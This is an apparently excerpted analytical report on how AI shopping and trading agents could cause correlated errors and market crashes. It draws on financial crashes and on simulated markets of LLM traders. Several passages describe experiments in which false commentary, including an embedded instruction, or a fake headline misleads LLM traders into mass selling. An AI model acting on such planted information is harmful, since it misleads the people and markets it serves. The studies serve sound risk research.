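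A shop that earns commission can have a reason to keep agents out even when they help its customers. With the original qualities and without agents, the shop would stock A and C and sell goods worth 0.81 per customer. When customers use an agent, the most it can sell is 0.75 per customer, mainly because A sells for less. Its commission falls by about 8%, while customers' average gain rises from 1.21 to 1.55.

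These results assume that the AI knows exactly how much each customer values quality and that no seller can manipulate the AI. They also leave out production costs and new sellers. If the AI is biased, the price effects could be quite different.

### Evidence from real markets

Guo, Xu and Zhang cite Adobe Analytics figures showing that traffic from generative AI tools to US retail websites rose 693% during the 2025 holiday season, though from a small base. These figures don't measure whether an agent changed what people bought or what they paid.

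Some of these effects also occur among human shoppers. Studies of online shops have found that ranking and labels affect sales, and when Williams-Sonoma introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker, sales of its existing model increased. The same influences would plausibly affect sales to agents, but it is less clear that the effects would be as large as in ACES, where agents saw only one page and were not shopping for a particular buyer.

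The real-market evidence on algorithms and prices that Hadfield and Koh cite concerns sellers. In simulations, independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, which could happen even if every buyer were human. Related evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began using algorithmic pricing in 2017.

Experiments with real models in artificial shops are the source of the findings on market shifts after a model update, price premiums and the advantage for known brands. The price effects of delegation come from theory, and congestion among buying agents remains a theoretical possibility. Retailers could test for shifts after an update fairly easily by recording which model made each purchase and comparing sales just before and after the update. Customers using other models over the same days would be the control group.

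## What crashes in automated trading show, and how far they apply to shopping

When a model update moves a third of a watch's buyers to other brands, the maker loses those sales, but the damage normally stops there because the agents all switch at once and no switch causes another. In a cascade, each mistake helps to cause the next, so the total damage can grow far beyond the original error.

Financial markets provide the best evidence on cascades among automated decision-makers. Two episodes, in August 2007 and May 2010, are especially well studied. Neither involved LLMs, which researchers have so far tested as traders mainly in simulations.

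### The losses of August 2007

In the week of August 6, 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suddenly lost heavily. They were quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose hundreds of stocks to buy and hundreds to sell short. Selling short means borrowing a stock and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. These funds buy and short stocks of equal total value, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect them. Yet newspapers soon reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far, and one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

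The funds kept their trading records secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, so it makes money when prices bounce back. They calculated its returns with ordinary borrowing, where $100 of the fund's own money supports $100 of purchases and $100 of short sales, and with positions four times as large:

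| August 2007 | Ordinary borrowing (2:1) | Heavy borrowing (8:1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The fund that borrows heavily loses a quarter of its money in three days and then recovers most of it on the fourth. It ends the week about 5.5% down if it keeps its positions throughout, but about 24% down if it sells everything on Thursday night. (Khandani and Lo give the first loss as 1.72%, but they add up the daily returns instead of compounding them.)

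Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds had to sell a portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on mortgages. Those sales pushed down the prices of the stocks the funds owned, and buying back the stocks they had shorted pushed up the prices of those stocks. Other funds with similar portfolios lost money on both their holdings and their short positions.

Because the funds had borrowed money, their losses then forced them to sell more. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and $800 million of positions, the most that its lenders allow at 8:1. If it loses $25 million, the remaining $75 million supports only $600 million of positions, so it has to close $200 million, or eight dollars for each dollar lost. Those trades push prices further in the same direction, which adds to other funds' losses.

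The funds had similar portfolios because they looked for patterns in the same historical data, often with the same commercial risk software. Funds that share a strategy can lose money together whether or not the strategy is a good one. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying every stock with an odd identification number and selling short every stock with an even one. It has no economic logic, but if one large fund abandons it quickly, everyone else who uses it loses money.

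The popularity of such strategies also encouraged funds to borrow. As more money went into them, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. A fund needed leverage of nearly 8:1 in 2006 to earn what it had earned at 2:1 in 1998.

In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to date the selling more precisely. It seems to have begun in July, followed by a burst on the morning of August 1 and a longer one from the market's opening on August 6 until about 1 p.m. Then, on August 8, market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy when others want to sell, seem to have cut back their trading. Many of them were hedge funds that had no duty to keep trading and had just lost money two days in a row.

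This evidence is all indirect, and Khandani and Lo repeatedly call it speculative. They can't say who sold first, or whether a lender forced the sale. Several managers may each have decided to reduce their borrowing without realising how many others held the same stocks. Still, Friday's rebound fits a temporary rush to sell much better than a discovery that the stocks were worth less, which would have affected prices for longer.

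### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

In a flash crash, prices in a market with automated trading fall very fast and largely recover soon afterwards. In the best-known one, in May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

The official account is a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It starts in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that lets traders bet on the S&P 500 index of large companies. The high-frequency traders in the timeline are firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less and try never to hold much:

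| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 2:32 | Bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous, and buyers were becoming scarce. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts. The high-frequency traders built up a holding of about 3,300. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts. The price fell about 3% in four minutes. |
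| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price soon began to recover. |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finished. |
| 3:00 | Most individual stocks had largely recovered. |

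The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes a loop in which the program's sales raised the volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

This loop is weak if each contract changes hands only once, because 100 contracts sold by the program add 100 to the volume and lead it to sell nine more. If each contract changes hands ten times, the same 100 sales add 1,000 to the volume and lead to 90 more sales. At about 11 trades per contract, the loop would sustain itself. The 27,000 contracts traded in 14 seconds show how volume could rise sharply with hardly any new buyers.

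By then the market was extremely thin. Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's owner, CME Group, told the US Senate that just before the pause, several traders sold only 1,100 contracts between them and the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. CME Group (2010) later urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

Individual stocks had a separate crisis. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell them had automated systems that stopped trading when prices moved too fast. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used. The consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. At one moment Apple's shares sold for almost $100,000 each. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

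#### The dispute over the cause

The official report gives the selling program a central role, and one comparison in it supports this. The same company had earlier sold 75,000 contracts through a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, while the one on May 6 took about 20 minutes. But the markets were calmer the first time, so speed may not fully explain why the outcomes differed.

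The program's sales can't have been enough on their own to cause the crash. It sold only about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling, and other traders easily bought the remaining 40,000 or so during the recovery. Press reports named the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney, the firm said it was one of possibly 250 trading at the time. Chilton (2010), one of the CFTC's commissioners, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

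High-frequency traders were the other main suspects. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011) examined the exchange's records of who made each E-mini trade and concluded that these traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. The traders bought at first, then competed with other sellers to sell what they had bought. The version published in 2017 instead emphasizes the finding that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell.

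The two findings are compatible. These firms always sell soon after they buy, which is harmless when others want to buy the contracts, but on May 6 too few people did. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Kirilenko and the other researchers stress that such intermediaries can bear only limited risk. If this is right, the crash didn't require any high-frequency program to malfunction or behave unusually, and testing each program on an ordinary day would have revealed nothing wrong.

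In 2015 US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash. They charged him with spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to move the price, in this case large E-mini orders. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year, but his plea doesn't show how much his orders contributed.

### Correlated programs that caused no crash

Similar trading programs don't normally make markets unstable. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2009) studied trading between banks in the euro–dollar, dollar–yen and euro–yen currency pairs. Its data covered most of the world's trading of this kind in 2006 and 2007, and showed how much people and programs bought and sold each minute.

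Chaboud and colleagues explain in slides from 2012 that the data separate trades between two people, between two programs, and between a person and a program in each role. This makes it possible to detect similar strategies. If programs placed half of all orders and everyone traded with a random partner, a quarter of trades should be between two programs. But if the programs all want to buy euros at the same moment, they can't buy them from each other, and the fraction falls. The researchers found fewer trades between programs than random matching would produce.

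Even so, Chaboud and colleagues found no evident causal link between algorithmic trading and higher volatility. If anything, prices moved less when programs did more of the trading. One likely reason is that some of the programs were correcting the same pricing errors. If euros cost less when bought through dollars than when bought directly with yen, every program that detects the gap will make the same trades. Those trades close the gap, which removes the reason to make more of them. Shopping agents that all choose the cheaper of two identical pairs of gloves have a similar effect, because they push the more expensive shop to cut its price.

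In the version published in 2014, Chaboud and colleagues add a qualification, reporting that the correlation doesn't seem to harm the market, "at least not on average". The full data run from September 2003 to December 2007, and an average over more than four years could easily hide a crash that lasted one afternoon. The study is strong evidence that correlated behaviour isn't enough to cause instability, but it does little to rule out rare crashes.

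### What turned similar behaviour into a crash

The difference between the currency markets and August 2007 lies mainly in what each trade made other traders do. A simple formula captures this. Suppose that every dollar of forced selling costs similar funds *k* dollars between them, and that every dollar they lose forces them to sell another *L* dollars. One dollar of sales then leads to *g* = *k* × *L* dollars of further sales, which lead to *g*² more, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total is:

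initial sales / (1 − *g*)

Let *k* be 0.1, an invented figure. With leverage of 8:1 (*L* = 8), *g* is 0.8, so an initial sale of $1 billion grows to $5 billion in total sales. At 2:1, *g* is 0.2 and the total is $1.25 billion. If *g* reaches 1, the selling continues until the funds have nothing left to sell or outside buyers arrive. *g* is similar to the branching ratio in Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, but it applies to money instead of compromised agents.

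When *g* is zero, a large simultaneous error stays the same size. When *g* is negative, the first trades make further trades less likely, as in the currency example, and the total is smaller than the initial error.

Five conditions pushed *g* up in 2007, in 2010 or in both. Most of them are missing from ordinary shopping:

| Condition | In the financial markets | In ordinary shopping |
|---|---|---|
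| Trades change the price that others see | Every sale pushed prices down | Purchases may raise a price, often slowly or not at all |
| The new price triggers more of the same trades | Losses made funds sell | A higher price puts buyers off |
| Borrowed money | Lenders' limits forced sales | Nobody has to act when a product's price changes |
| Speed | The worst of the 2010 fall took under five minutes | Agents can order within seconds, but delivery takes longer |
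| The other side withdraws | Market makers and other buyers left | Shops may run out of stock or block agents |

The second condition matters most. Suppose a false review leads agents to buy 10,000 extra pairs of ski gloves, and the shop responds by raising the price. If the higher price deters two other purchases for every ten extra sales, *g* is −0.2 and the final increase is about 8,300 pairs. Agents that respond too little to price would weaken this effect, but they would have to prefer higher prices to reverse it.

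Shoppers also rarely resell what they buy. A fund that owns a falling stock loses money and may have to sell, whereas a skier with leaky gloves can return them, keep them or throw them away. If thousands of people return their gloves, the shop has a serious problem. But discounting the returned pairs attracts buyers, which is the opposite of what happened to the funds. Paying by credit card doesn't change this, because the bank doesn't demand more money when the gloves' price falls.

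Speed is the condition that shopping agents meet most clearly. It makes a simultaneous error worse, since a million agents can act on a page with false information before anyone corrects it, but it doesn't create a cascade by itself. A shop also has hours or days to cancel an order before the parcel leaves, while the exchanges in 2010 could only cancel trades after the crash.

Trading and shopping also differ in what happens when the other side of a transaction withdraws. Accenture's share price fell to one cent when the last buyers left the market, whereas a shop that runs out of gloves normally marks them as out of stock, and the customer waits or goes elsewhere.

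Anyone who sees a sudden wave of bad purchases can test whether it comes from a simultaneous error or from feedback by correcting the original page, listing or model. If the bad purchases stop, the cause was a simultaneous error. If they continue because of something the earlier purchases changed, there is some feedback. A simultaneous error from a false page can affect only the agents that read it, but feedback can spread the failure to others.

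### Where shopping could still feed on itself

Bestseller labels are probably the most ordinary source of feedback. Suppose ten similar pairs of gloves each get 10% of 100,000 weekly purchases, and a false review raises a leaky pair's share to 15% for one week. That week, 5,000 buyers get the leaky pair instead of a better one. If the shop gives a badge to the previous week's bestseller, the leaky pair then gets it. In the ACES experiments, an "Overall Pick" label raised a product's share from 10% to at least 20%. A similar effect here would add 10,000 sales of the leaky gloves every week, even after someone corrects the review, because those sales would keep the badge in place.

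The mistake sustains itself, but the gloves' share stops at 20% instead of climbing towards 100%. Returns and bad reviews should eventually end the loop, unless the shop counts only sales. People follow bestseller lists too, so the loop can happen without agents, though it would be stronger if agents rely on the badge more than people do.

#### Tickets and hotel rooms

Scarce goods meet more of the conditions. People resell concert tickets, so a rising price can attract buyers who hope to sell at a profit. Agents could also treat scarcity as a reason to hurry. Suppose 1,000 travellers need rooms in a town with 1,200, and free cancellation lets their agents book two each to be safe. The first 600 travellers take every room, and the other 400 find nothing. If agents elsewhere learn from such shortages to book three rooms, the next town fills up sooner. The agents later cancel the extra bookings,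 perhaps too late for the hotels to fill the rooms.

Hotels that raise prices as rooms fill would normally slow this down. Higher prices don't slow it here because holding a second room costs nothing, whatever its price.

#### Purchasing by businesses

Companies buy repeatedly, hold stock, often use credit and can order far more than they need. Suppose each of several firms needs 100 circuit boards a month, but a supplier can make only 50 for each. The supplier fills half of every order. The firms' purchasing agents learn this and order 200, so the supplier fills a quarter. They then order 400, and it fills an eighth:

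| Month | Each firm orders | Each firm receives | Fraction of the order filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 400 | 50 | 1/8 |

The real shortage stays the same each month, but apparent demand doubles. The firms will cancel most of their orders once they have enough, even if the supplier has built a larger factory to fill them. Supply-chain researchers have long known of a related problem among human buyers, the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in final demand become large swings in orders further up the chain. Purchasing agents that share a model might make it worse by adopting the same rule in the same month. This seems to be the closest parallel to the hedge funds of 2007, although no evidence so far shows purchasing agents behaving this way.

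#### Sellers' repricing software

The clearest real example of a runaway loop in retail comes from sellers. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen described it in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A colleague wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book by Peter Lawrence. Used copies on Amazon cost about $35, but the two new copies were listed at more than $1.7 million each.

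Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules. One seller regularly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't have the book, and planned to buy it from the first if a customer ordered it. Each rule makes some sense alone. Together they multiply the price in every round by:

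0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

A price that rises almost 27% a round takes about 51 rounds to go from $135 to more than $23 million. The price peaked on April 18. The next day the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the second soon cut its own to $134.97.

Demand would normally have stopped the spiral long before the price reached $23 million, since nobody buys a biology book for even $1,000. But each program responded only to the other's price, not to its own lack of sales. In this case, the problem also arose because the two programs were different. If both sellers had used the first rule, the price would have drifted slowly downwards.

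The book's high price did little harm because no customer had to pay it. A loop that pushes prices down costs sellers more, because customers will buy at the low prices. In December 2014 a fault in the repricing service RepricerExpress cut the prices of many products on Amazon's British site to one penny for about an hour, and shoppers placed many orders before the sellers could react. The cause was an error in one shared program, not a loop between two. But after either kind of failure, buying agents that constantly look for bargains could empty a seller's warehouse in minutes, and the seller would bear the loss on every order it couldn't cancel.

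## What happens in simulated markets of LLM traders

Researchers have begun to run market experiments with LLMs as traders. In a simulation, they know what the asset is worth and control what each trader reads, which nobody could do in the real markets of 2007 or 2010. The results seem to conflict. In some simulations, LLM traders make prices more accurate or copy each other less than people do. In others, they crash the price or inflate a bubble.

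### The same traders with true and false information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between the asset's price and its value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They then split each model's trade into two parts:

trade = λ × (value − price) + residual

The first part is corrective. If an asset worth $120 costs $100, this part is a purchase proportional to the $20 gap, which pushes the price towards $120. The residual is everything else, such as a response to a rising trend or a pessimistic analyst.

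Pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests had more similar residuals. Ability, together with whether the same company made both models, accounted for 48% of the variation in similarity between pairs using one measure of ability and 58% using another. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself. Averaging the residuals of an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only from 0.021, the figure for a single model, to 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5.

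Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies wouldn't address the main cause of correlated failures. Their evidence is thin. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs, and one unusual model could produce much of the trend. A weak model that answers partly at random, for example, will correlate poorly with all the others. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. That is too few to show that the company doesn't matter, especially since larger studies of test answers and attacks found at least some extra similarity between models from the same company.

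Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a shared residual isn't always a shared mistake either. Following analysts is sensible if they are usually right. And if every model trades less than proportionally when the gap is large, perhaps to save cash, that shared caution ends up in the residual because the formula is a straight line.

#### From single decisions to a market

Ross and colleagues then put LLMs into a market for one asset, alongside "noise traders" who buy and sell at random. The asset's value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and drops to $90 after two thirds. Each LLM trader receives recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the value. The price moves with the balance of buying and selling.

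As LLMs replaced noise traders, the average gap between price and value shrank for all three models tested. The traders' similarity did no harm here because they all pushed the price toward value. In markets with only LLM traders, the average gap was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap.

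In the last experiment, every trader also received eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the LLMs still tracked the value better than noise traders did. When all eight pieces said the estimate of the value was 25–30% too high, the error rose with the share of LLM traders. With only LLMs in the market, it was five to seven times as high as with only noise traders.

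The false commentary also included an instruction to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures obedience. If every trader complied, the price of an asset worth $100 would settle at around $77 to $80. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Obedient traders would produce figures near 50%, which could be mistaken for random trading. Once the price is near the false value, they would buy when it dips and sell when it rises, and only the purchases would move it towards the true value.

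Ross and colleagues ran each version with false commentary only three times. The effect is large enough that more runs probably wouldn't reverse it, though the exact multiple could change. A bigger limitation is that every market contained a single model, so the experiments didn't test whether mixing models would have reduced the error. The paper's title is about better models creating riskier systems, but no experiment compared markets across a wide range of model ability.

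*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) suggests one reason false information has so much effect. In its simulated market, LLM traders acted on their stated expectations more consistently than people typically do. An LLM trader is therefore more likely than a person to place an order based on a rumour it only half believes.

#### Family, environment and individual parts

To explain why agents' residuals move together, Ross and colleagues divide them again:

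residual = family part + environment part + individual part

All agents from one model family share the family part, which comes from the models' design and training. Every agent in the market shares the environment part. The individual part is unique to each agent and averages out in a large group. If the three parts are unrelated, the correlation between two agents is the fraction of the variance that comes from the parts they share.

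Suppose the family part has a variance of 30, the environment part 20 and the individual part 50. Now let false commentary raise the environment part to 200. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Ordinary news | Everyone reads false commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, same family | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Correlation, different families | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Non-diversifiable floor, one family | 50 | 230 |
| Non-diversifiable floor, five equally common families | 26 | 206 |

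Using five model families instead of one lowers the floor by 48% with ordinary news, but by only 10% when all the traders read the same false commentary. The environment part also includes the traders' starting conditions. They all began the simulation with the same cash and holdings, so they ran out of cash at similar times. Similarly, shoppers who all set an $80 limit might drop out of a market together.

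The formula treats the family parts as independent of each other, which fits poorly with the paper's main finding that capable models from rival companies behave alike. It therefore has to count any similarity between rival companies' models in the environment part, even though that similarity would remain if the agents read different news.

### One fake headline and 400 agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how three models responded to false information that contained no instruction. They told each model that it held 300 shares of a company and showed it recent prices. In half the cases, they added an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all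 of their shares.

The models also sold in response to some hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three always sold after reading a version of the fake press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Luna kept its shares in 318 of 324 cases after reading either a false tweet from a hacked Associated Press account or a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when it said "the President". Gemini had apparently recognised the old hoax, which wouldn't help with a new one.

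Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a stock worth $100, with agents that made the same choices as the real models. Each agent decided once every four minutes, the time that one popular trading system needs. Other traders, who knew the true value, bought whenever the price fell below $100. The table shows how far the price fell, on average, at its lowest point:

| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 Gemini agents |
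|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| A crash like that of 2010 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

The headline crash happens because agents make the same mistake within the same four minutes, not because of a cascade. Luna never trades on price changes alone, yet 400 Luna agents do as much damage as 400 DeepSeek agents. The other two rows do involve feedback. DeepSeek often sells after a large fall if it has already lost money on the shares, so each sale makes the next more likely. Gemini sometimes does the same, but it also buys after some falls.

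The size of the headline crash depends heavily on how fast the agents sell. The 400 agents together own 120,000 shares, the same number sold in the ten-minute sale. In the model, the traders who know the shares' value buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100. The ten-minute sale releases 200 shares a second, so the price settles about $2.50 below $100. The agents who see the headline sell about 470 shares a second, which would lower the price by almost $6. The rest of the fall comes mainly from order size, since one sale of 300 shares can move the price by 12 to 60 cents. With 200 agents, about 90% of runs crashed when each agent sold in a single order, and none did when each split its sale into four orders. With 400 agents, every run crashed either way.

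The number of agents matters just as much. Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The headline caused one in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

#### Mixing the models or the timing

With an equal mix of the three models, the market still crashed in every headline run with 400 agents, because all three sell on the headline. The mix reduced the damage in the 2010-style crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, because Luna doesn't respond to falling prices.

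Varying the timing helped more. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents. With 600 agents, the figure was back up to 97%.

#### Limits inside and outside the model

US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average. Wang and Saxena simulated a 5% band around a five-minute average. The pause never started in 300 main runs, because the agents sold over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

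Two limits enforced outside the LLM worked much better. One automatically freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The other caps each agent's holding and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Together they reduced the fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1% and removed the agents' effect on the other two shocks.

Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, a common rule that automatically sells shares once they have lost a set amount, here 3%. This made things far worse, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limit, and the rule triggered those sales without involving an LLM.

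A headline can probably crash the simulated market more easily than a real one. Every agent holds the same stock, almost all of them see the headline, and none can look for a second source. The market is also thin, though Wang and Saxena found that 3,000 agents could crash one ten times as deep. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, so 3,000 would be less than 2% of them. However, those 3,000 would all have to own the same stock.

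### Less herding than among people

An experiment at the US Federal Reserve seems to be evidence against this. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether LLM traders herd, meaning they ignore their own information and follow other traders. They gave LLMs a trading task that 32 finance professionals in London had done in an earlier experiment. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal, which is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier traders did. The price adjusts after each trade.

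In one version, following the private signal is always best. People did so in 46% of decisions and the LLMs in 61%. In another, the price adjusts so slowly that copying earlier traders sometimes pays. People followed their signal 51% of the time in that version, and the LLMs 97%. The LLMs never herded in either version, but Hansen and Lee estimate that people herded in only about 5% or 6% of decisions, so the difference is small.

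These figures are averages over four models, all now old. In a later version with the same title, Hansen and Lee (2026) show that the models differed widely. When following the signal was always best, Llama 3 did so 98% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro did so less than 40% of the time, less often than people did. Those two models mostly acted on one kind of signal and declined to trade on the other.

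The LLMs avoided herding partly because they overlooked useful evidence. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, but with the earlier trades included, it was worth 96 or 83, so buying was right whatever the signal. Agents that leave out the same evidence make the same error even when different signals lead them to different trades, so an absence of herding doesn't mean that their mistakes are independent.

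The result also depends on the models' instructions. When Hansen and Lee included guidance on when copying would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions and their average profit roughly quadrupled. Trading firms would have good reason to add such instructions. Nagaraj and Lee note that, in their model, profitable herding increases the worst losses just as mistaken herding does.

The LLMs also shared a sensitivity to how signals were coloured. Hansen and Lee tested two colour codes and explained each in the instructions. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the LLMs followed their signals 99% of the time. When the colours were swapped, that fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the LLMs bought on bad news or sold on good.

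### Bubbles without false news

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found that some LLMs can push a price far above its value with no false information at all. (This is Maxime Saxena; Nitesh Saxena co-wrote the crash study.) Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earn more if they are accurate. The asset pays a dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, which makes it worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. The agents know both numbers, but not the formula that sets the price:

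price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Forecasts in these markets are nearly self-fulfilling. If all the agents expect a price of 200, the price is 193, so anyone who follows the trend seems to have been right. Human participants produced bubbles in five of six such markets.

Saxena and colleagues first tested 15 models in markets where all six agents used the same one. Four models always produced a bubble, meaning a price above 300 for at least three periods, and a fifth model did so 40% of the time. Seven produced no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, stayed at or close to 60. Bubbles were most common among moderately capable models, which could extrapolate a trend but didn't work out the value.

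The best models agreed with each other here too, but on the right price, so this result doesn't fit a simple rule that better models are more dangerous. Several showed signs of familiarity with the original 2008 experiment, which may have helped some of them, although none could recall how high its bubbles had gone.

Even good models didn't reliably keep a mixed market stable. Saxena and colleagues combined six different models, only two of which formed bubbles by themselves. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm period. The better models had started to follow the trend, because sticking to 60 is unprofitable when the price is rising.

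Gemini 3 Flash did this most skilfully. In a market with five agents running on the bubble-forming Qwen3-14B, it predicted their forecasts, earned 38% more than they did, and made the bubbles rise and burst faster. In the same position, GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously, earned less than the Qwen agents, and slowed the bubbles down. Replacing one agent could therefore make the market more or less stable, depending on the new agent's model. Saxena and colleagues tested only one combination of six different models, so the bubble rate of one half may not apply to other combinations.

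### Buyers and sellers who wait too long

In the experiment closest to trade in goods, traders received no news and could not resell what they bought. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) set up a double auction in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, in which buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their asking prices until a bid meets an asking price. Eleven buyers each had a private maximum price between $0.75 and $3.25, and eleven sellers each had a private minimum in the same range. In theory, six trades at about $2 would create the largest total gain, $7.50 per round.

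A classic experiment from 1962 found that people approach this result within a few rounds. Markets of LLMs did so more slowly or not at all:

| Fifth and last round | Trades | Share of possible gains achieved | Typical distance from the $2 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 67% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 91% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 72% | 28.1% |
| People in 1962 | 6 | | 3.5% |

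The agents mostly improved their offers by one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 held out longest, rarely closing a deal until the bid and the asking price had almost met, and many rounds ended before that happened. In its worst round, it achieved 36% of the possible gains, or about $2.70. The smallest model did best, mainly because its buyers raised their bids in larger steps.

An agent that holds out for an extra cent risks only its own deal, but when every agent does so, the market loses many deals that would have benefited both sides. The agents had different private values and nobody misled them, so the loss came from a bargaining habit they shared. Struski and colleagues note that more time might allow more trades. The human figures also come from a single session, while the model figures are averages of ten runs.

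### What the traders shared, and whether it was true

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the markets are compared by what the traders had in common:

| Market | What the traders shared | Was it a good guide? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Record of past trades; each also had a private signal | Usually | No herding unless told when it pays |
| Ross and colleagues, neutral commentary | An estimate of the asset's value | Yes | More accurate prices |
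| Ross and colleagues, false commentary | Eight false comments | No | Errors five to seven times as large |
| Wang and Saxena, headline | One false report | No | Flash crash |
| Wang and Saxena, 2010-style crash | A falling price | No | Deeper crash if the model sells on falls |
| Saxena and colleagues | True facts and past prices | The facts were, the rising prices weren't | Depends on the models |
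| Struski and colleagues | A way of bargaining | No false information | Too few trades |

Hansen and Lee measured whether traders with separate information copy each other. Ross and colleagues and Wang and Saxena instead gave all the traders the same information and observed how they responded. LLMs that are reluctant to copy other traders can still all believe the same headline. Hansen and Lee say they didn't study what happens when many traders use the same model.

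Shared information can make prices overshoot even when it is true. Wang and Saxena also simulated genuine bad news that cut the stock's value by 8%. With 400 agents and no outside limits, the price fell to between 9.6% and 11.1% below the new value before recovering.

Wang and Saxena's market differed from Ross and colleagues' accurate market because the traders responded differently to the price. Ross and colleagues' traders knew roughly what the asset was worth and bought less as the price approached that value, so their buying stopped by itself. Wang and Saxena's agents had no estimate of the value and sold everything in response to the headline, however far the price had already dropped.

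### What carries over to agents that buy goods

The finding about shared false information should carry over best, since shopping agents on several models may all read the same false review.

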